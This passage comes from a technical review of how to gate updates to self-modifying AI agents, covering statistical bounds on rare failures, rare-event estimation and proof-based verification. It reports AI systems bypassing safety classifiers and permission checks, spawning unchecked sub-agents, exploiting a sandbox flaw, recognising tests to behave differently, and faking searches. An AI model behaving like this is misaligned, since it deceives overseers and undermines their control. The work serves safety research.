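*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how safety changes when agents modify their own weights, memory, tools or workflow to do better at ordinary tasks. One coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, saved its experience from earlier tasks in a memory. With this memory, its refusal rate on the 160 requests for malicious code in the RedCode-Gen benchmark fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Another system searched for better ways to organise its own steps, and its refusal rate on the same benchmark fell from 46.3% to 6.3%. Both methods kept what helped with the tasks without checking whether the agent still refused harmful requests.

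The declines were so large that a gate that ran those 160 requests on every candidate would have caught both, so the obvious remedy is to add a safety criterion to the gate. *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that edits its own safety instructions and skills. A candidate must raise the average reward by a set margin without doing worse on safety, harmless tasks or quality of execution. With the model Qwen3.5-4B, the rate of successful attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark fell from 2.37% to 0.79%, and success on harmless tasks rose from 59.8% to 61.9%. The method also retrains the model, so these figures don't show how much the gate contributed.

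*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) kept the model fixed and let only the safety harness evolve, again accepting changes by a rule that weighs safety against usefulness. Successful attacks fell from 8.6% to 5.5% on the benchmark used for the evolution, and a harm score on a second, unseen benchmark fell from 19.8% to 9.8%. But evolution aimed at safety can also reduce it. Among the systems compared with *SHE*, SafeHarness, a fixed set of protections, let through 17.1% of attacks, while a version with an evolving memory let through 19.6%. For attacks that came through tools, the figure rose from 4.9% to 13.1%.

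These studies measure failures that happen at least once in a hundred attempts. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would not show up in any of them.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a candidate goes through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), which drops below 5% when np exceeds 3. So with 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 3/n. No failures on all 160 RedCode-Gen requests would only show a rate below about 1.9%. SGM made no false acceptances in 2,000 simulated runs, but its true rate could still be as high as about 0.19%, by the slightly more cautious formula that Wu and colleagues use.

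To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, a gate needs 300,000 clean trials. If 100 updates must each pass this test and share a 5% error budget equally, each test runs at the 0.05% level. The 3 in the formula then becomes ln(1/0.0005) = 7.6, and each update needs 760,000 clean trials. The table also includes the open-ended schedule from the section on error budgets.

| Test | Error level | Clean trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 | Below 1 in 10 million |
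| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single update | 5% | 3,000 | 300,000 | 30 million |
| Each of 100 updates, equal shares | 0.05% | 7,600 | 760,000 | 76 million |
| Update 100, open-ended schedule | 0.0005% | 12,200 | 1.2 million | 122 million |
| Update 1,000, open-ended schedule | 0.000005% | 16,800 | 1.7 million | 168 million |

Sharing the budget across 100 updates multiplies the number of trials by 2.5, whereas requiring a rate 100 times lower multiplies it by 100.

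The gate can save trials by testing for harm only after a candidate has passed the test on its score. If the designer allows for at most ten harm tests in a run of 100 candidates, each test gets an error level of 0.5%, a tenth of the 5% budget, and needs about 530,000 clean trials. The total falls from 76 million trials to 5.3 million.

A rule that allows no failures also rejects many safe candidates. A candidate that fails once in a million trials is ten times safer than required, but it has only a 47% chance of completing 760,000 trials without a failure. To pass nine times in ten, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 7 million. A gate could allow a few failures instead, but it would then need even more trials.

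Comparing two versions is even harder. Suppose the current version fails once in 100,000 tasks and the new one fails twice as often. A test at the 5% level with a 90% chance of detecting the difference needs about 2.4 million trials of each version. For rare harms, a fixed ceiling on the failure rate is therefore much easier to enforce than a rule that no change may make things worse. But a ceiling allows the rate to rise gradually towards it over many updates.

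The trials must also be independent draws from the tasks the system will meet. Running 300 prompts 1,000 times each gives 300,000 trials, but they provide little evidence about a 301st prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the wording matters. In the study, a model rewrote harmful questions in 25 ways without trying to trick the system under test. For one question, the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 19% chance with the worst rewrite.

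### Estimating rare failures with fewer trials

A failure count loses information, because a prompt that almost caused a failure counts the same as one that came nowhere near. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information by measuring, for each test prompt, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to estimate the highest one that a much larger set of prompts would contain.

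The method expresses each failure probability as 10^(−x) and assumes that x shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If, in a set of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 reaches a probability of 10^(−3) and one in 1,000 reaches 10^(−2), then x has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. The forecast for the worst prompt in 10,000 is then 10^(−1.33), or 4.6%, and for the worst in 100,000 it is 10^(−0.89), or 13%. A developer could therefore learn from 1,000 harmless-looking answers that a large deployment will probably contain a prompt that fails about 13% of the time.

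Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they measured each probability by sampling whole answers, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

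Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, note that the method assumes the straight line continues beyond the data and the test set contains the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. On real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasts of how likely a reply was to open with an offensive word were too low for all 11 models they tried, in one example by 1.8 orders of magnitude. Training models to make the forecast fit better cut its squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model must keep a password secret. They warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure, since a model could learn to leak the password later in its reply, which the score doesn't measure, though their own models did not do this. A self-modifying system could exploit the forecast in the same way if its proposer can see it.

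*Importance sampling* estimates how often a model gives harmful answers to a single prompt. The tester builds an altered model that misbehaves more often, samples from it, and weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that is 1,000 times more likely under the altered model counts as a thousandth of a failure. Angell and colleagues make the altered model by adding a vector to the original's internal activations. They can estimate a harm rate near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, while sampling from the original model takes 10 to 20 times as many. They also found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when asked each one once, but 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts, so a test that samples one answer per prompt can miss most of the harmful questions a model will sometimes answer.

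In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter the model's weights instead and estimate rates as low as one in a billion. For some events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. After training, 128 samples gave estimates within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true rate in 95% of repeats. The researchers used small models (GPT-2 and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma) and chose events whose true rates could be checked.

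Reweighting the results keeps the estimate right on average, but not in every run. If the altered model almost never fails in one of the ways the original can, most runs will miss that kind of failure, and the estimate will usually be too low. Both methods need access to the model's weights, which a developer has but an outside auditor usually doesn't.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's answers. The method draws random prompts, keeps the fraction with the worst answers, creates variations of them whose answers are at least as bad, and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, the remaining answers are as bad as those to the worst 1 in 1,000 random prompts. The method found extreme cases with as few as 200 evaluations, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude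 Sonnet 4.6. So far it covers only excessively long and repetitive answers. The random prompts are also artificial, so the probabilities can be used to rank models but not to predict how often users will see the behaviour.

A developer can estimate how often a new model will misbehave by replaying past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates OpenAI later saw in use. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same. The method's worst error was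 on a habit of using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which was 21 times as common as predicted, probably because the simulation differed from the real environment. Very rare failures are also easy to miss, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

A gate can reject a candidate based on any of these estimates. Accepting a candidate on that basis is riskier, because the error-budget theorem applies only to tests with a proven error level, and an extrapolation has none. If forecasts are often wrong by a factor of ten, a designer who wants a rate below 1 in 100,000 should at least require a forecast below 1 in 1,000,000.

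### Failures that more trials won't reveal

All these sample sizes are enough only if the test can produce the failure. A benchmark of isolated coding puzzles gives an agent no database to delete, so even a million clean trials are no evidence about whether it would delete one. In Schwarzer and Niekum's password game, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts drawn at random from these prompts would contain no such attacks about 87% of the time, and a test set drawn only from ordinary prompts would never contain any.

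Real use reveals behavior that tests miss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally starting sub-agents with the checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A gate with 400 tasks would catch at most 0.04 such cases per candidate on average, even if its tasks prompted this behavior as often as real use does.

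A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Tests were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

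Other developers' models show similar signs. Anthropic found that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. It described Claude Mythos 5's rate of test awareness as significant and noted that the model doesn't always put this awareness into words. According to a summary page called *Evaluation Awareness*, the internal activations of the earlier Mythos Preview pointed to a suspected test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Test awareness was already a problem in 2025, when Anthropic withheld the full findings of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because it didn't trust them to represent behaviour in real situations, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025).

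A candidate that recognises tests may still behave well outside them, but its test results are weaker evidence that it does. Suppose it recognises 98.9% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Only about 8,400 of 760,000 clean trials would then be evidence of how it behaves in use, and the bound on its failure rate would be 1 in 1,100 instead of 1 in 100,000. Self-modification makes this worse because the gate keeps whatever does well on tests. Even if nobody intends it, a change that improves behaviour only under test conditions passes as easily as one that improves it everywhere.

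Replayed traffic is harder to recognise as a test. Williams and colleagues measured test awareness in three ways, and in the simulated conversations each measure stayed within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real use. Agents are harder to fool because the simulation must also invent the results of their tool calls. When a model was asked to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator. Giving the simulator access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services raised this to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

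Some self-modifying systems train a new version on text written by an old one. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that checking this text for harmful content isn't enough, because it can pass on traits that aren't visible in it. They instructed a *teacher* model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers in the right format, then trained a *student*, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

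More harmful traits also passed from teacher to student through numbers. In one test, the teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave malicious answers to almost 10% of ordinary open-ended questions. The original model gave no malicious answers, and students trained on numbers from a normal teacher gave them less than 1% of the time.

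The effect depends on the two models being closely related, and it mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if both models start from the same weights and the teacher has moved a small step away from them, a small enough training step on *any* of the teacher's outputs moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at least not away from it. The numbers have no hidden meaning that a filter could find. Showing them to a model in its prompt, without training on them, did not pass on the trait.

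Systems that only rewrite a harness around a fixed model therefore don't face this risk, but a system that trains each version on the output of the last one meets the condition almost exactly. A bad trait could get past every filter on the data, so the gate has to test how the successor behaves on questions unrelated to the training task.

### When several different tests help

Suppose each of three tests misses 10% of harmful changes, and a change must pass all three to be accepted. If the misses are independent, all three tests miss one harmful change in 1,000. Now suppose that 4% of harmful changes are invisible to every test, and that each test independently misses 6.25% of the rest, so each still misses 10% overall. All three tests then miss about 40 harmful changes in 1,000.

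| Number of tests | Harmful changes missed, independent tests | Harmful changes missed, 4% invisible to all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.02% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 4.00% |

If a system proposes 100 changes and a tenth are harmful, three independent tests leave a 1% chance of accepting at least one harmful change. If the tests have the shared blind spot, the chance is 33%, and adding more tests of the same kind barely lowers it. Adding one test of a different kind that catches nine-tenths of the harmful changes the others can't detect would cut the share of harmful changes missed from 4% to about 0.4%.

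Requiring a candidate to pass several tests doesn't use up extra error budget, because each test can run at the candidate's full error level, as in Feng and colleagues' comparisons against every approved model. But it does reject more good candidates. If each of three tests independently rejects 10% of good candidates, together they reject about 27%.

A designer can plant faults to check whether two tests tend to miss the same ones. If each test misses 20 of 200 planted faults and their misses are independent, about two faults should escape both. If 12 escape both, the second test adds much less than its own miss rate suggests. The result applies only to the kinds of fault the designer thought to plant.

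Tests that look different can still share a weakness. Williams and colleagues, Angell and colleagues and most of the agent benchmarks use an automatic judge to decide whether an answer was harmful, and if one judge scores ten sets of prompts, its mistakes can affect all ten results. Tests are less likely to share a weakness when they use different evidence. SHE inspects each proposed edit for shortcuts before running it. Replayed traffic covers ordinary use, and adversarial prompts cover situations too rare to appear there. Probes of a model's internal activations can detect that it is aware of being tested even when its text never shows this. Monitoring found the permission workarounds in Mythos 5.1, while an outside partner caught the same model using a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach.

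## How much improvement a fixed risk budget allows

If each test uses a fixed amount of evidence, a gate with a finite error budget gradually loses the power to accept good changes. Several theorems that seem to show that improvement must eventually stop depend on this condition, but a gate can collect more evidence per test.

### Finite risk with endless acceptances

Scrivens adds a condition on power to the finite-sum condition on risk described earlier. Let δ_n be the probability that the gate accepts the nth proposal if it is unsafe, and let power be the probability that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. The δ_n must add up to a finite total, while the powers must add up to infinity, so that the expected number of accepted changes has no limit. Both conditions are needed because a gate could meet the first simply by rejecting every proposal, or the second simply by accepting every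 proposal.

Suppose the gate bases its decision on some measurement of the proposal, such as a test score. The *likelihood ratio* of a result is how many times more probable that result is for a safe change than for an unsafe one. Scrivens's proof that the two conditions conflict has three steps:

1. The gate accepts when the result falls in a certain set. Its error rate δ is the probability of that set for unsafe changes. Its power is the same probability with each result weighted by its likelihood ratio.
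2. Very high likelihood ratios are rare among unsafe changes, so a small set can gain only so much from the weighting. *Hölder's inequality* makes this exact: power ≤ C × δ^β. Here β is a number below 1, and C grows as β approaches 1 and as safe and unsafe changes become easier to tell apart.
3. Suppose δ_n shrinks like 1/n^p with p above 1, which gives the risks a finite sum. Power then shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(pβ). A β close enough to 1 makes pβ greater than 1, so the powers have a finite sum too.

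For example, if the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow normal distributions whose means are one standard deviation apart, then setting β = 2/3 shows that power is at most 2.7 × δ^(2/3). At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, this limit is 0.6%, and the best possible gate has a power of 0.33%. If that kind of gate spread a 5% budget over an endless run, using the open-ended schedule from the section on error budgets, it would accept about 0.6 changes on average, even if every proposal were safe.

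The theorem has an exception for some schedules, such as 1/(n ln² n), that have a finite sum but shrink more slowly than any 1/n^p with p above 1. With normally distributed scores, power then falls so slowly that its sum is infinite, and both conditions hold. Scrivens regards only the faster schedules as practically relevant, but Sengupta considered one of the slower schedules for self-modifying agents.

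For a run of fixed length, the exception makes little difference. With N proposals and a total risk of B, the best policy gives every test the same error level, B/N. The largest expected number of accepted safe changes is then:

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and Δ is the distance between the means in standard deviations. A risk budget of B = 0.05 divided equally among N = 1,000 tests allows each test a 0.005% risk, and Φ⁻¹(0.00005) = −3.89. With Δ = 1, power is Φ(−3.89 + 1) = 0.19%, or about two acceptances in 1,000 tests. With Δ = 3, power is Φ(−3.89 + 3) = 18.7%, or about 187 acceptances.

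| Proposals (B = 0.05) | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 29 | 187 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 78 | 782 |
| 1 million | 7.6 | 439 | about 10,000 |

At a separation of one standard deviation, a thousand times as many proposals yield only four times as many acceptances. But the formula overstates the risk when some proposals are safe, because B is the expected number of unsafe acceptances if every proposal is unsafe. If a designer knew that at most a tenth of 1,000 proposals were unsafe, each test could run at ten times the level without the expected number of unsafe acceptances exceeding B. At Δ = 1, the gate would then accept about ten of the 900 safe changes instead of 1.7.

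### Gates that never run the change

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested the theory mainly on a 240-parameter neural network that steers a simulated robot past obstacles. The proposals were random changes to the parameters, and a change was unsafe if it made the robot hit something. Eighteen classifiers predicted whether a change was unsafe from the parameters, or from summary statistics of them, without running the changed network.

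All 18 failed to meet the two conditions. A Bayesian classifier accepted about 32% of the safe changes and 24% of the unsafe ones. Another classifier, retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. On three standard robot simulations, the measurements of safe and unsafe changes differed by only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, so no threshold could have worked well.

The failures reported at larger separations are less convincing. On artificial data with means two standard deviations apart, the best classifier accepted 86% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones. This counted as a failure because a constant error rate adds up to infinity over endless changes. But Scrivens's own formula implies that a stricter threshold on the same data could accept up to 95 of 500 safe changes with a total risk of one.

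The experiments also included gates adapted from safe reinforcement learning, which try out the changed controller. When these gates could run the full safety check, two of the three accepted no unsafe changes. The results are therefore good evidence against judging a network's safety from its parameters, but not against testing the network.

Scrivens also proves that if the error level falls as 1/n², the number of labelled examples needed to train the classifier grows as n⁴. A gate that tests each candidate directly needs far less data, as the sample sizes below show.

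### When the evidence per test is limited

Scrivens's theorem assumes continuous changes to parameters, so it doesn't formally cover edits to prompts and code. Wu and colleagues give a simpler result that does. Suppose no test result is more than M times as likely for the actual candidate as for one that is no better than the incumbent. The same limit then applies to the total probability of the results that lead to acceptance. So if a test has level α, meaning it accepts a candidate no better than the incumbent with probability at most α, it accepts the actual candidate with probability at most M × α. If the levels of all the tests add up to at most δ, the expected number of acceptances in the whole run is at most M × δ.

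A finite expected number of acceptances means that acceptances eventually stop, with probability one. This holds for every schedule with a finite sum, including the slow ones that Scrivens's theorem does not cover. They fall outside the theorem only because the likelihood ratio is unbounded for a normally distributed score, whereas it is bounded for a test with a fixed number of pass-or-fail questions.

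Suppose every test contains ten questions on which the versions differ, and no candidate has more than a 70% chance of winning any of them. The most favourable result, ten wins, is (0.7/0.5)^10 = 29 times as likely for the best candidate as for one equal to the current version, so a 5% budget allows at most 1.4 acceptances on average, however long the run. The sign test with the open-ended schedule allows only 0.3 on average, and from the seventh test onward even ten wins out of ten isn't enough to pass.

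With 100 differing questions, M is about 4 × 10^14 and the bound gives no useful limit. Wu and colleagues make the same point about their own tests of 512 observations, for which M can be as large as 2^512. Their theorem shows that acceptances eventually stop, but this may happen long after any real run would have ended. They also state that controlling the run-level error does not by itself force a system to stagnate.

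### Collecting more evidence per test

Both theorems keep the quality of the tests fixed, but a larger test separates good candidates from useless ones more clearly. Suppose a candidate is five points better than the current version, and the two versions differ on a quarter of the benchmark's questions. On a test of n questions, its expected score is √n/10 standard deviations above that of a candidate equal to the current version. This distance is Δ, so Δ is 1, 2 or 3 for tests of 100, 400 or 900 questions.

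Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many fresh paired samples are enough to accept a candidate with true gain μ, when the gate may miss it with probability β:

n = (2/μ²) × [√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β)]²

As with the betting test, the number of samples required grows slowly as the error level α_k falls. The formula is for the cautious Hoeffding test described earlier, and the table applies it to a five-point gain with 90% power, a 5% budget and the open-ended schedule. The last column gives the approximate number of samples required for the sign test when the versions differ on a quarter of the questions.

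| Test number | Paired samples, Hoeffding | Paired samples, sign test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9,500 | 1,050 |
| 10 | 14,700 | 2,100 |
| 100 | 20,100 | 3,250 |
| 1,000 | 25,200 | 4,400 |
| 1 million | 39,800 | 7,600 |

A gate that enlarges its tests at this rate accepts nine out of ten such candidates at every stage of the run, and the run-level error never exceeds 5%. A gate can therefore keep accepting changes indefinitely with finite total risk, as long as the supply of evidence keeps growing. The impossibility results in these theorems apply only to tests of fixed size and to tests that predict safety without trying the change.

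A thousand tests would still take about 23 million fresh paired samples by the Hoeffding formula, or about 4 million with the sign test. If one run of an agent on one task costs ten cents, and each pair takes two runs, 4 million pairs cost $800,000. Reusing data is cheaper, but it raises the smallest gain that REUSE, the gate described earlier, can detect.

The size of the gains matters much more than the number of tests. Going from the first test to the millionth multiplies the sign test's requirement by about seven, while shrinking the gain from five points to half a point multiplies it by 100. On any score with a maximum, gains must eventually shrink. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, point out that if every accepted change lowers the true error rate by at least τ, the number of accepted changes can't exceed the total possible reduction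 divided by τ. For example, a system that could at best cut its error rate from 30% to 10% can accept no more than 20 changes worth a point each.

Suppose each accepted change instead closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The twentieth gain is then about an eighth the size of the first and takes roughly 55 times as many questions to detect, if the versions still differ on the same share of questions. A real system is likely to reach gains too small to detect in practice, or the ceiling that Cai and colleagues derive, long before the error budget makes progress impossible. At that point, though, the system loses little if the gate stops accepting changes. Scrivens's condition on power doesn't account for this, because it counts accepted changes regardless of size.

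### Limits on what the system can become

Collecting more evidence helps only if the amount of evidence keeps pace with the range of systems that self-modification can produce. Learning theory can guarantee that, given enough examples, the predictor a learner chooses will do nearly as well on new data as the best one it could have chosen, whatever the task. This guarantee requires the family of possible predictors to have limited *capacity*, usually measured by the *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

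In an example from Wang, Dorchen and Jin, an agent uses the sign of a polynomial to sort points on a line into two classes, and it may raise the degree whenever that improves the fit. A polynomial of degree d can change sign up to d times, so it can label any d + 1 points in every possible way. With 50 training examples, an agent that reaches degree 49 can fit any labels, including random ones. A perfect score on those examples is then no evidence that the agent will classify new points correctly, even though each increase in degree looked like an improvement.

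According to the paper's main theorem, the guarantee survives self-modification if and only if all the versions the agent could reach by its own rules, taken together, have a finite limit on their capacity. Limiting the capacity of each version separately isn't enough, because versions that are simple individually can be complex as a collection.

They also propose an acceptance rule called Two-Gate, unrelated to Cai and colleagues' rule of the same name. A change must improve the validation score by more than a set margin, and the new version must belong to a family whose capacity the designer limited before looking at the validation data. The margin allows for the largest error anywhere in the family, so the gate can use the same validation set indefinitely, even if the proposer sees every score.

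Such a margin can require a very large validation set. Suppose the model is fixed and the harness around it can contain up to 5,000 characters, stored as 40,000 bits, so that there are about 2^40,000 possible harnesses. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound guarantee that all their scores are accurate to within five points only if the validation set has about 5.5 million tasks. Even then, the gate would have to require a measured gain of more than ten points.

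The theorem is also about guarantees that hold for every possible task. A system can grow too large for those guarantees to hold and still learn well on the tasks it actually meets, as large neural networks do. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge this, but they argue that a system that keeps expanding its own capacity can't rely on doing the same. The result is a good reason to cap the size of prompts, memories and code, but it doesn't mean that a system without a cap will fail.

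### Proof instead of testing

A gate that accepts only proved improvements makes no sampling errors, so it has no error budget to divide. *Goedel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a self-modifying program that works this way. The program contains a formal description of its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility function, the quantity it is meant to maximise. One part of the program searches for a proof that switching to a particular new program now has higher expected utility than continuing the search. When it finds one, the program switches.

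The proof must cover all the later changes that the first one makes possible, so a sound proof rules out changes that lead to ruin later. The machine can even change its utility function, but only if doing so is better according to its *present* one. It doesn't make improvements it can't prove.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the loop current agents use becomes a Gödel machine if a proof checker replaces its evaluator and a proof searcher replaces the part that writes changes. If the search runs out of time without finding a proof, the system stays as it is.

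*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if evaluation has no time limit, any gate that always reaches a decision and rejects every change that isn't an improvement must also reject some improvements. For example, a candidate might solve one more task than the incumbent but stop working altogether if a certain other program ever finishes. To judge such candidates correctly, the gate would have to determine whether the other program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. The problem remains even if the gate is allowed a limited rate of random errors. Limiting the evaluation and the number of proposals removes it, but then the gate's guarantee covers only the score on that limited evaluation.

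Useful proofs also need a model of the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that any proof about an agent's effect on its environment depends on assumed prior probabilities, and even on the assumption that the agent's memory is reliable. Wu and colleagues likewise say the practical difficulty is obtaining the model and the proof for a complex learning system. Nobody knows how to write down axioms from which one could prove that a change to a language model's prompt will solve more users' problems.

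### Trusting a successor's reasoning

If the new version will approve changes itself, the present version must also prove that whatever the new one proves will be true. If both use the same axioms, this amounts to proving that its own reasoning is sound. By *Löb's theorem*, a formal system of the usual kind can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. It therefore can't approve proofs before anyone has found them. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that a self-modifying agent can't even affirm the soundness of its reasoning before the change.

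An agent could approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency* also considers limiting which parts of its code the machine may rewrite, or using the successor only to prove theorems, never to act. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead weakens the agent's self-knowledge. Its agents don't always know whether they know something, and Löb's theorem no longer follows in the resulting logic.

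A fixed checker outside the system can still verify changes one at a time, because it examines finished proofs and doesn't rely on the reasoning that produced them. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) uses this arrangement for agents that rewrite their own code for proving theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A runtime that the agents can't change re-checks every proof against the original statement, whatever the agents report about their own success. It also rejects commands that could replace the statement with an easier one. These checks guarantee that accepted proofs are valid, but whether a rewritten agent proves more theorems than the old one must still be tested statistically.

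### Proving that small changes are safe

Scrivens's alternative to testing is a *ball verifier*, which proves a much more modest property than the Gödel machine does. It starts from a controller that has passed a safety check on a fixed list of scenarios:

1. Measure the margin m, the closest the robot comes to an obstacle in any scenario.
2. Find a *Lipschitz constant* L, a number such that moving the parameters by a distance d moves the robot's path by no more than L × d.
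3. Accept any change that keeps the parameters within m/L of the starting point. The path then moves by less than m, so the robot can't reach an obstacle.

In one experiment, m was 0.326 and L was 44.6, so the radius of the ball was 0.0073. The verifier accepted all 500 proposals, and none was unsafe. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for the full safety check.

Scrivens compares this with the poor record of the classifiers, but the proposals the ball verifier judged were about 30 times smaller than those the classifiers judged. The ball verifier accepted no proposals of the classifiers' size. It checks only for safety, so a change it accepts need not be an improvement. A system can also keep accepting changes forever without leaving the ball. When the search did aim for better performance, a single ball allowed an average improvement of about 3%.

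Moving beyond the ball requires a new safety check at its edge and a new ball around that point. A chain of ten balls improved the robot controller by 10% on average. In a simulated arm with obstacles in its workspace, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten balls, and the reward stopped rising after the sixth. So a gate based on proof can run out of margin, just as a statistical gate runs out of risk budget.

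One of the five runs with the arm also made six false acceptances in 400 checks. A valid proof would have ruled these out, but in most experiments Scrivens only estimated L, by trying random changes and multiplying the steepest response by a safety factor. For controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens also calculated constants that are provably large enough. These were 7 to 770 times the estimates, and they shrink the ball in proportion. For language models, the provable constants allow two to 12 training steps before the next full check, with the fewest for the largest model.

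The test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, used an estimated constant. A change counted as safe if the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 random changes inside the ball met this standard, but so did 92 of 100 outside it. With only 50 trials, the failure rate inside the ball could still be as high as about 6%. The standard also has little to do with harm, since a model can predict text well and still write malicious code on request.

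Scrivens applied a closer proxy for harm to Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, during 200 steps of training. The ball verifier accepted 158 steps without further checks. The other 42 triggered a safety test of ten adversarial prompts, and the model passed every time. In a second run with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 tests, and the final version counted as unsafe. The ten-prompt test was evidently too weak, and a gate that made no false acceptances should not have left an unsafe version in place. Scrivens nevertheless takes these results as evidence that the mechanism works with any safety test.

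### Exact checks and wrong specifications

When a complete check is possible, a proposer can use far more feedback than a statistical gate could safely give it. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) shows this by repairing small logic programs that have eight yes-or-no inputs. The checker compares each program's output with the required output on all 256 combinations of inputs. When it rejects a program, it gives the proposer one combination on which the program failed. This feedback cut the average number of checks from 1,094 to about ten, and every accepted program was still correct. Because the check covers every input, an accepted program cannot fail on untested inputs, as a program overfitted to a sampled benchmark can.

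The result is only as good as the *specification*, the formal statement of what the program must do. In another of Lu's examples, a function looks up an item in a list of three and should return a default value when the position is out of range. A faulty repair handles positions that are too high but returns the last item for position −1. A checker whose specification covers only positions 0, 2, 3 and 4 accepts this repair every time, even if it makes no random errors. A checker that covers every position from −3 to 4 rejects it.

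*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that a series of accepted changes can raise the score used to test each change while the true score falls. More samples and stricter error levels can't correct this mismatch, and it can get worse as a run continues.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that rewrites its own harness, with scoring in a separate environment that the agent can't read or alter. Even so, two verifiers written by its operator were exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them. The system holds back any change with a suspiciously large gain until someone reviews it. When it runs without people, it tests the gate on known cases, searches for exploits and has the final result independently rechecked before approving the change. These precautions address the specification, which neither a proof nor an error budget can check.

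## Keeping the guarantee valid while the system changes

A self-modifying system can break its own run-level guarantee even if every statistical calculation is correct. Wu and colleagues' theorem holds only while each test keeps its stated error rate and the levels of all the tests stay within the budget. The system's changes can undermine both conditions, for instance by altering the evaluator or changing the kind of tasks users bring.

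### A procedure for each update

The same steps work for edits to a harness and for changes to a model's weights:

1. Keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget where the system can't write to them. Keep the test data where it can't read them either.
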